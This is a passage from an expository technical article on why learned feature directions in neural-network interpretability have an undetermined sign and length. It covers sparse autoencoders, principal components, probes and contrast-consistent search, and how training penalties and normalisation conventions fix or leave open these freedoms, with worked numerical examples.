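# Sign and Scale Ambiguity in Learned Feature Directions

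## What a feature direction is and how two of them are compared

A feature direction is a vector in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as the sentiment of a film review or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, relies heavily on such vectors. The methods for finding them often don't determine which end of the vector counts as positive (the sign ambiguity) or how long the vector is (the scale ambiguity). Neither ambiguity causes much trouble when someone studies a single vector, but both can cause problems when someone compares two vectors from different training runs, layers or models.

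### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of n numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. This space is called the activation space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, so each token gave one vector with 512 entries.

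Most current language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name "residual stream" to the running vector that connects these layers. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token, and each layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one block in simplified form as

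r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. At any depth, then, the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers wrote. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and the number stays the same from the first layer to the last.

In theory, the individual entries need not mean anything, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that single coordinates are special, and they tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm. The theoretical point is still why researchers look for vectors at any angle instead of reading the entries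 one at a time.

### Properties as directions

The working assumption is that many properties correspond to directions in activation space. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), if two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A network can also represent more features than its space has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The directions are then only nearly at right angles, so each feature interferes slightly with the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

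Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples contradict the strong form, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Results also depend on how the property is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, found that one direction is often enough to steer a yes-or-no concept such as refusal. For concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, whole subspaces shifted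 away from the origin steered more reliably. Questions of sign and scale concern the properties that a single vector describes reasonably well.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the inner product of (3, 4) and (2, 1) is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The inner product of a direction with an activation is a score for how strongly the property is present. Researchers steer the model towards the property by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation.

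### A sparse autoencoder on one input

The most common tool for finding many directions at once is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units, called a latent, has an encoder vector, which detects a pattern in the activation, and a decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. The decoder vectors form the dictionary, and researchers usually take a latent's decoder vector as its feature direction.

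On one activation x, an SAE of the kind Bricken and colleagues trained works as follows. It subtracts a fixed vector b, takes the inner product of the result with each encoder vector e_i, adds a constant c_i, and sets negative results to zero. What remains is the code, one coefficient f_i per latent. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector d_i by its coefficient, sums them and adds b back:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

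A hypothetical SAE has three latents and a two-dimensional activation space, with b = (1, 1) and every c_i = −0.1. For the input x = (3.2, 2.6), the encoder acts on x − b = (2.2, 1.6).

| Latent | Encoder vector | Before ReLU | Coefficient | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.14, 1.52) |
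| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

The contributions plus b come to (3.04, 2.52), close to the input but slightly short of it in both entries.

Three directions in a plane can rebuild the same point in infinitely many ways. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 0 would give (2.2, 1.6), but so would coefficients of about 4.33, 0 and 2.67. Training therefore minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the penalty favours the first solution, whose coefficients sum to 3 instead of 7. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron, most closely. They deliberately chose this fairly weak method because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

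The step that sets coefficients to zero comes in several versions:

- ReLU, the one in the example, zeroes negative values and leaves positive ones alone. Small positive values get through as well, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) blames for latents that register as active when they should not.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the rest. Some implementations, including the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), apply ReLU first so that no coefficient is negative.
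- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, usually one that each latent learns for itself, so the number of active latents varies from token to token, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

For the values 0.9, 1.9 and −1.5, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the second latent, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first two. With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, whereas reaching a target number with JumpReLU takes extensive tuning, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input.

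### Other ways to get a direction

An SAE needs no labels, but it returns thousands of directions that nobody asked for, and someone then has to work out what each one responds to. If the concept is known in advance, simpler methods will do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set several of them side by side:

- The first principal component of a set of activations is the unit vector along which they vary most, once their mean has been subtracted.
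- The difference in means is the average activation over texts that show the concept, minus the average over texts that do not.
- A linear probe is a classifier. Training adjusts a vector w until its inner product with an activation, squashed to a number between 0 and 1, predicts the label.

In each case the score for a new input is its inner product with the direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies its principal-component method to the differences between paired examples instead of the activations themselves. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues found that the difference in means, despite its simplicity, was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and that SAEs were not competitive at either detection or steering.

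The difference in means and a probe can give different vectors for the same concept without either being wrong. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why with a distinction from neuroimaging. The difference in means is a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A probe is a "filter", the direction along which the concept is easiest to read, and it gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the difference in means is (1, 1), and the noise has variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. If the noise is bell-shaped, the best linear classifier divides each entry of the difference by the noise variance in that coordinate, which gives (0.25, 1).

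### Length and cosine similarity

Researchers mostly use the angle between such vectors to measure how far apart they are. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle, and it equals the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling either vector does not change it. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / (5 · 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The pattern and filter above have a cosine similarity of about 0.86.

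An SAE latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which can point in different directions. Latent 1 in the table has encoder vector (1, −0.75) and decoder vector (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8 between them. A comparison of latents therefore has to specify which vector it uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compare both in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Two random directions in a plane often have a cosine of 0.5 or more, but this is very unlikely in high dimensions. In n dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 4,096 the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 is 32 standard deviations from the mean. A strongly negative cosine can also be informative. In work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights had very negative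 cosine similarity. They suggested that these neurons may be erasing information by reading a direction from the residual stream and writing back its negative.

### Why people compare features

The most basic reason to compare feature directions is to see whether a finding repeats. An SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed, so training with a second seed gives an independent run on the same data. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models and took this as a hint that features exist beyond any one model. Paulo and Belrose tested the related hope that a network has a single correct decomposition for SAEs to find, and their runs often learned different features. The result of any such test depends on the rule for deciding when two vectors count as the same feature.

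Researchers can also compare directions across layers. What one layer writes into the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so a researcher can look for the layer where a feature first appears and check whether later layers keep it, change it or delete it. A third use is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. A direction in the fine-tuned model with no close counterpart in the original may be something the extra training added. If the comparison misses a counterpart that does exist, the direction will wrongly appear to be new.

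A match between two feature directions is easy to miss when their signs differ. Suppose two runs on the same two-dimensional activations each report a direction for some property, the first (3, 4) and the second (−0.6, −0.8). Multiplying the second vector by −5 gives the first, so both lie on the same line through the origin. Such a line is called an axis, and it does not distinguish a direction d from its opposite −d. The vectors have a dot product of −5 and lengths of 5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is −5 / (5 · 1) = −1, the lowest possible value. On the activation (2, 1), the first direction gives a score of 10 and the second a score of −2. A researcher who ranks candidate pairs by cosine similarity would put this pair last, below pairs of perpendicular vectors, which have a cosine similarity of 0.

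## Why the data do not fix a direction's sign or length

The vectors (3, 4) and (−0.6, −0.8) can describe the same property because a reconstruction depends only on the product of a direction and its coefficient. If a latent has direction d and coefficient f, then for any number c other than zero

f · d = (f/c) · (c · d)

Suppose a feature has coefficient f = 2 and direction d = (3, 4), so their product is (6, 8). Multiplying the direction by c = −0.2 and dividing the coefficient by c gives (−0.6, −0.8) and −10, and the product is still (6, 8). The activations constrain only the product, so collecting more of them cannot distinguish the two descriptions. A positive c other than 1 changes the direction's length, c = −1 changes its sign, and any other negative c changes both.

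### The same identity for a whole dictionary

An SAE has many latents, and each of them has its own c. Let the matrix A hold the decoder vectors as columns, and let F hold the coefficients, with one row per latent and one column per input. Leaving aside the fixed vector b, the reconstruction is AF. A second dictionary A′ with code F′ gives exactly the same reconstruction whenever

A′ = APD and F′ = D⁻¹PᵀF

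Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column by its own non-zero number. Pᵀ undoes P and D⁻¹ undoes D, so A′F′ = APDD⁻¹PᵀF = AF.

In the earlier small SAE example, the first two latents had decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and coefficients 0.9 and 1.9, so their weighted sum was (2.04, 1.52). If we swap the two latents, double the decoder vector that now comes first, and reverse the sign of the other, the decoder vectors become (1.2, 1.6) and (−1, 0). With coefficients of 0.95 and −0.9, the sum is still (2.04, 1.52).

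For this reason Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, say that uniqueness, taken literally, is "ill-posed". Someone who sees only the data cannot tell which version of the dictionary generated them. There are infinitely many versions because lengths vary continuously. Even with lengths fixed, a dictionary of 4,096 latents has 2^4096 sign patterns, or about 10^1233.

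The dictionary thus has three freedoms: order, positive scale and sign. In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) add a fourth, rotation, and consider it by far the worst because it replaces each direction with a mixture of several. Reconstruction alone permits any such mixing, since AF = (AM)(M⁻¹F) for every invertible matrix M. Sparsity rules out this mixing. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), so one active latent becomes two. Permutations, rescalings and sign flips never add active latents, because they leave zeros as zeros.

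### What removes each freedom

If every decoder vector must have length 1, the scaling factor c can only be 1 or −1, so the order and signs of the latents remain undetermined. If instead the code must be non-negative, the activation f and its rescaled value f/c must both be at least zero. This forces c to be positive for any latent that is ever active, so order and scale remain undetermined. Under both constraints, c must equal 1 and only the order remains undetermined.

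Researchers can also remove the ambiguity in the latents' order by ranking them. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct its input from the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on, which moves the most useful latents to the front. They prove that the best solution is the true dictionary itself if the decoder vectors have unit length, the codes are non-negative and sufficiently sparse, and the true directions are ranked by how often they are active. Strictly, no two directions can be equally common, since a tie would leave their order open.

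Non-negativity can also help resolve rotational ambiguity. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers with exactly as many neurons as there are underlying variables, which are themselves sparse and non-negative. Without further constraints, the best network recovers the variables only up to an arbitrary linear mixture. If the neurons' activations cannot be negative and the network also minimizes its activity, each neuron must encode one variable, leaving only the order and positive scale undetermined. In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with and without a final ReLU both recovered the mixture almost perfectly, but only those with the ReLU separated the variables.

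### Why a ReLU latent has a fixed sign

The identity for one direction assumes that something can supply the new coefficient f/c. In an SAE that is the encoder's job. A ReLU latent computes ReLU(u), where u is the inner product of the input with the encoder vector, plus a constant. Rescaling is possible because

c · ReLU(u) = ReLU(cu) for every c > 0

*Parameter Symmetries* describes how to rescale a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The same method applies to a latent.

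*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this rule "positive-scaling symmetry". The first latent of the small SAE has encoder vector (1, −0.75), constant −0.1 and decoder vector (1, 0). Doubling the encoder vector and constant and halving the decoder vector raises the latent's coefficient from 0.9 to 1.8, but its contribution is still (0.9, 0).

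The equation fails for negative c. With u = 0.9 and c = −1, the left side is −0.9 and the right side is ReLU(−0.9) = 0. Flipping the latent's encoder vector, constant and decoder vector together therefore produces a different latent, which is inactive on this input and active on inputs where the original was inactive. If the input minus b is (−1, 1), the original has u = −1.85 and adds nothing, while the flipped latent has coefficient 1.85 and adds (−1.85, 0). So (3, 4) and (−0.6, −0.8) could be the same principal component from two runs. As encoder and decoder directions in two ReLU SAEs, however, they would belong to latents that respond to different inputs.

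Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that an invertible matrix applied before a layer of ReLUs can be compensated for by another matrix afterwards if and only if it combines a permutation with positive rescaling. They also transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

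Other activation functions have different symmetries. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that tanh and sine allow flips, since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u) and the same holds for sine, but do not allow rescaling. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, do not allow rescaling either. Among the SAE variants, JumpReLU behaves like ReLU as long as the threshold is scaled by the same factor as the input. TopK is stricter because it compares latents with one another. With k = 1 and values of 0.9 and 1.9, tripling the first to 2.7 would make TopK keep the first latent instead of the second. The latents in a TopK encoder can therefore all be rescaled by the same positive factor, but not each by a different one.

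### When sparsity determines everything else

Sign and scale remain undetermined even with plentiful data and a strict limit on active latents. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem shows exactly what sparsity can determine. It relies on the spark condition, which requires that two different k-sparse codes (codes with at most k nonzero coefficients) never produce the same activation.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a code with at most 2k non-zero entries that gives zero. A spark greater than 2k rules this out, so the condition holds. The small SAE's three decoder vectors lie in a plane and any two of them are independent, so the spark is 3. This is greater than 2k for k = 1 but not for k = 2, and the codes (1,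 2, 0) and (4.33, 0, 2.67), which each have two active latents, gave the same point.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the theorem to SAEs as follows. Fix k and the number of latents K, and write C(K, k) for the number of ways to choose k latents out of K. There is a set of k · C(K, k)² k-sparse codes with this property: if two dictionaries A and A′ satisfy the spark condition, and A′ can reproduce with k-sparse codes of its own every activation that A produces from the set, then

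A′ = APD and F′ = D⁻¹PᵀF

for some permutation matrix P and some diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. In the original version only A has to satisfy the spark condition.

The case k = 1 shows why the data leave sign and scale undetermined. Each activation is then a multiple of a single column of A. If A′ reproduces an activation along a column of A using one latent, some column of A′ must be a multiple of that column. Two columns of A cannot match the same column of A′, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So the columns pair off one to one. The proof requires the multiplier in each pair to be non-zero, but not to be positive or of any particular size.

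With more active latents the geometry is similar. Suppose k = 2. Activations that use latents 1 and 2 fill a plane, those that use latents 1 and 3 fill another, and the two planes meet in a line, the axis of latent 1. Sparse data can locate this line exactly, but the line does not fix the direction's sign or length. If the code is non-negative, each plane narrows to a wedge, and the wedges meet in a ray, which fixes the sign but not the length.

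The theorem describes an ideal case and requires far more data than is used in practice. For 4,096 latents with only two active at a time, the formula gives about 140 trillion codes. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) reduces this to about 34 billion for the same case, and shows that small noise causes only proportionally small errors in the recovered directions. Even 34 billion is about four times what Bricken and colleagues used, and SAEs usually have far more than two latents active. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller datasets may well be enough. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE brings it closer to the theorem's conditions, since it enforces exact sparsity and reduces the reconstruction error, but in real models that error does not reach zero.

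### What each method leaves free

| Method | Order | Length | Sign | Other freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | By variance | 1 by convention | Free | Rotation among components of equal variance |
| Singular value decomposition | By singular value | 1 by convention | Free, but left and right vectors flip together | The same rotation of both sets where singular values are equal |
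| Independent component analysis | Free | Free | Free | Mixing among Gaussian sources, if there are several |
| Signed sparse coding | Free | Free unless constrained | Free | None if the uniqueness theorem applies |
| Non-negative SAE | Free | Free unless constrained | Fixed | None if the uniqueness theorem applies |
| Difference in means | Single vector | Distance between the means | From the labels | None |
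| Supervised probe | Single vector | Irrelevant to accuracy | From the labels | None in the usual regularised case |
| Contrast-consistent search | Single vector | Irrelevant to accuracy | Free | Which property it finds |

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because variance along an axis is the same in both directions. Kanavati and colleagues illustrate this with simple shapes. An elliptical cloud of points has a clear long axis, but nothing about the ellipse distinguishes one end of that axis from the other. If the cloud is circular, the variance is the same along every axis, so the components can come out at any angle.

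The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where σ is a positive number (the singular value) and u and v are unit vectors (the left and right singular vectors). Replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the term unchanged, but flipping only one would require a negative σ, which the definition excludes. Zhang (2015), in *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, proves that when all the non-zero singular values differ, these paired flips are the only changes to the vectors that preserve the matrix. When some are equal, one can rotate the corresponding left vectors by any amount, provided the right vectors rotate in the same way. Correcting the sign of a left vector without also flipping its right vector therefore gives a product that no longer equals the original matrix.

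Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the data as a linear mixture of independent sources and estimates the mixture that makes the sources as independent as possible. Reordering, rescaling or flipping the sources does not affect their independence, so ICA cannot recover their order, scale or sign. Users normally give each source a variance of 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign. If two or more sources are Gaussian, ICA cannot even recover their individual directions, because once they have equal variance, their joint distribution is the same under any rotation.

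Labels remove the sign ambiguity. If activations average (4, 5) on positive film reviews and (1, 1) on negative ones, the difference in means is (3, 4), which points towards positive sentiment because the researcher subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Its length, 5, is the distance between the two averages. A probe also gets its sign from the labels, but its length matters less. Multiplying the probe vector and its constant by ten leaves every input on the same side of the boundary and only makes the probabilities more extreme. A score of 0.5, for example, becomes 5, which raises the probability from 0.62 to 0.99. The length a probe has after training depends on how well the classes separate, any penalty for large weights and when training stops.

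### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe that does without labels, and it shows what happens to the sign when they are missing. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it to recover the answers to yes-no questions from a model's activations. They write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of each group from that group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "Yes". The probe then assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

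(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. This second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

Reversing the probe vector and its constant replaces each probability with 1 minus itself. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01. After the reversal, p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9. The loss is still 0.01, but the probe's answer has changed from "Yes" to "No". When the two probabilities do not add up to 1, the losses can differ slightly, but the formula treats the two statements alike, so the difference does not indicate which is true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a later version of the second term that makes the losses exactly equal.

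Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each test set under both labellings and reporting the better score. On average, CCS reached 71.2%, against 67.2% for a calibrated version of asking the model directly. Taking the better labelling makes no difference when a probe is well above chance, but it inflates the scores of weak probes. On a test set of 400 questions, random guessing would score about 52% on average instead of 50%. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the "Yes" end without labels, using conjunctions of statements. For a related method, which uses the top principal component of the differences between paired activations, the research group EleutherAI simply picks the sign that gives the higher accuracy on labelled training examples.

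CCS has a deeper ambiguity as well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss while tracking that property instead of truth. One can construct such a probe by reversing the answers to only some of the questions. Reversing all the answers is harmless because a second flip restores them, but reversing only some changes what the probe measures. The proof allows probes of any form, and linear probes are more limited. In the paper's experiments, though, CCS sometimes picked up properties other than knowledge.

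A probe's random starting point can also affect the result. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using one layer of Llama-2-7b. On a dataset of numerical comparisons, accuracy at the answer token was 100% for essentially every seed. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. They attribute such cases to datasets that do not isolate a single contrasting property. Their own method computes the direction directly from the data, so it does not depend on the seed.

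### Differences that no flip or rescaling can explain

The differences between two SAE runs are harmless if each latent in one run has a partner in the other and the same constant c relates their coefficients on every input. For example, if a latent's coefficient is always twice its partner's and its decoder vector is half as long, the two are the same latent at different scales. If the ratio changes from input to input, or no latent in the other run lies near the same axis, the runs differ by more than a rescaling.

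Dictionaries from different training runs differ in more than order, length and sign. Song and colleagues compared dictionaries with a score that ignores these three properties and equals 1 when nothing else differs. TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. In a synthetic test with 80 true directions and 160 latents, each run matched the true directions well (0.95), but the runs matched each other less closely (0.77). Because there were more latents than true directions, several latents could fit the same true direction about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

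Removing the freedoms in advance does not guarantee that training runs will agree. In theory, the ranked SAEs of Wang and colleagues have no freedom left. But on synthetic data with 100 true directions, their matched latents from two seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for standard SAEs.

Ordinary networks show a similar pattern. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another trained from a different seed, using a map that could only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors. At most layers the combined network lost less than about 10% in accuracy. An unrestricted linear map lost noticeably less, so the neurons of the two networks were not simply reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

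Two SAEs that share a dictionary can still disagree about which latents are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Their definition of agreement allows for reordering and sign flips. A small example is the pair of codes (1, 2, 0), which uses latents 1 and 2, and (4.33, 0, 2.67), which uses latents 1 and 3.

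## How training conventions fix the length of a direction

A non-negative code fixes the sign of each SAE latent's direction but not its length. If the direction is lengthened and the latent's activation is reduced to match, the reconstruction stays the same but the sparsity penalty usually changes, so a training recipe needs a rule for the length.

The classic L1 penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients. In the small SAE from earlier, the first two latents had coefficients of 0.9 and 1.9, which sum to 2.8. Doubling both decoder vectors and halving both coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the sum to 1.4. With a factor of 1,000, the sum falls to 0.0028. The same two latents are active throughout, so the code is no sparser. Without another constraint, training would keep shrinking the coefficients towards zero and lengthening the decoder vectors. For this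 reason, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) say in *Jumping Ahead* that L1 training needs a further constraint on the weights.

Without a constraint on the length of the decoder vectors, the penalty is also no longer a sensible way to choose between solutions. In the earlier example, the code (1, 2, 0) had a lower penalty than (4.33, 0, 2.67) because its coefficients have a smaller sum. If decoder vectors 1 and 3 become ten times longer, the first code becomes (0.1, 2, 0), with a sum of 2.1, and the second becomes (0.43, 0, 0.27), with a sum of 0.7, so the second now has the lower penalty. According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), rescaling can shrink any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, so the problem isn't specific to L1.

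### Two standard remedies

The first remedy is to keep every decoder vector at length 1 by dividing it by its length after each training step. Many implementations also remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes. That part would only change the vector's length, and the division would undo the change.

Suppose the decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, 0). Their inner product is 0.6, so the part of the gradient along the vector is 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Removing it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the decoder vector. A step of size 0.1 against this gradient gives (0.536, 0.848), which has length 1.003. Dividing by that length gives (0.534, 0.845), which has the same length as the original vector but a slightly different direction.

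The second remedy leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty to

λ Σ f_i · ||d_i||

where ||d_i|| is the length of decoder vector d_i. For any c > 0,

(f_i/c) · ||c · d_i|| = f_i · ||d_i||

so rescaling a latent no longer changes its penalty. The first latent of the small SAE costs 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, and with a doubled decoder vector it costs 0.45 · 2 = 0.9. The product is the length of f_i · d_i, the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this the "reparameterisation-invariant L1" penalty.

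When every decoder vector has length 1, the two penalties are equal. Any SAE with free lengths has a unit-length version with the same reconstruction and weighted penalty. The two remedies therefore have the same best solutions and differ only in how training reaches them. Repeated normalisation interferes with the running averages of past gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Llama Scope* that removing part of each gradient adds noise to those averages and makes training less efficient.

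Both remedies still penalise large contributions, so neither prevents shrinkage, in which the reconstruction is smaller than the activation. Suppose an activation lies exactly 2 units along a single unit-length decoder vector, and the sparsity penalty has weight λ = 0.2. Minimising (2 − f)² + 0.2f over the feature's coefficient f gives f = 1.9, so the reconstruction falls short by 0.1, or λ/2.

### Anthropic's change of recipe

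In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used unit-length decoder vectors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 reports a switch to free lengths and the weighted penalty. The team believed this switch was its most important change. With large dictionaries, the old method had often produced higher losses, many near-duplicate latents, or many dead latents, which never activate. With the new method, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The team had also changed other things, including the initial weights, and hadn't tested each change separately.

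Rajamanoharan and colleagues give more direct evidence from training Gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. They had to re-initialise dead latents during training when they used the ordinary L1 penalty, but not when they used the weighted penalty.

Free lengths are awkward to work with after training, so Anthropic rescales the finished SAE to give every decoder vector unit length. It divides each latent's decoder vector by its length and multiplies the latent's encoder vector and constant by that length. For example, a latent with encoder vector (0, 0.625), constant −0.05 and decoder vector (1.2, 1.6) becomes one with encoder vector (0, 1.25), constant −0.1 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Its coefficient on the example input rises from 0.95 to 1.9, and its contribution stays at (1.14, 1.52).

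The switch to free lengths didn't cover every kind of SAE at once. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes free lengths for Gated SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. It also reports a problem that can occur when part of a training setup leaves the scale uncontrolled. Gated SAEs have an auxiliary loss that normally treats the decoder as frozen. With free lengths, the decoder vectors kept shrinking while a multiplier in the encoder kept growing, so the team had to unfreeze the decoder in that loss.

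By January 2025, Anthropic had moved to JumpReLU and a different penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) give it as

λ Σ tanh(4 · f_i · ||d_i||)

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Contributions of length 0.1, 0.5 and 1.9 give penalties of 0.38, 0.96 and 1.00, so a very strong latent is penalized hardly more than a moderately strong one. The total penalty is therefore close to the number of active latents, and shrinkage largely disappears for the strong ones. A second, much smaller term applies to latents that fall below their thresholds and helps keep them from dying. It also contains ||d_i||, so rescaling a latent together with its threshold leaves the whole loss unchanged.

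*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the widely used open-source library SAELens, includes settings that match this recipe. The guide classifies SAEs with the plain L1 penalty as a legacy architecture.

### Thresholds and rankings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active latents (L0) when training their JumpReLU SAEs. Rescaling a latent together with its threshold leaves it active on the same inputs, so this penalty needs no rule about the length of the latent's direction.

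TopK has no sparsity penalty that rescaling could reduce, and *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* lists it as an exception to the scaling problem. Length still matters because TopK ranks latents against each other. Tripling a latent's coefficient from 0.9 to 2.7 while shortening its decoder vector from length 1 to ⅓ leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, but can lift it above a latent with a coefficient of 1.9. Keeping all decoder vectors at unit length prevents this. He et al. instead ranked latents by f_i · ||d_i|| rather than f_i when training Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Under this rule, the rescaled latent scores 2.7 · ⅓ = 0.9, the same as before, and still ranks below 1.9.

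Keeping the contributions that rank highest by this product also gives the smallest reconstruction error if the decoder vectors are at right angles and together rebuild the input exactly. In that case, leaving out a contribution of length L adds L² to the squared error, so dropping the 0.9 adds 0.81 and dropping the 1.9 adds 3.61.

Many SAEs that rank their latents during training use thresholds instead afterwards. He et al. convert their TopK SAEs to JumpReLU after training, choosing a threshold that leaves k latents active on average. SAELens does something similar when it saves a BatchTopK SAE. In the converted SAE, whether a latent is active no longer depends on the other latents, so a user can freely rescale it along with its threshold. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses this freedom to measure each latent's value relative to its threshold, after which the decoder vectors no longer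 have length 1.

### What a penalty on the weights does

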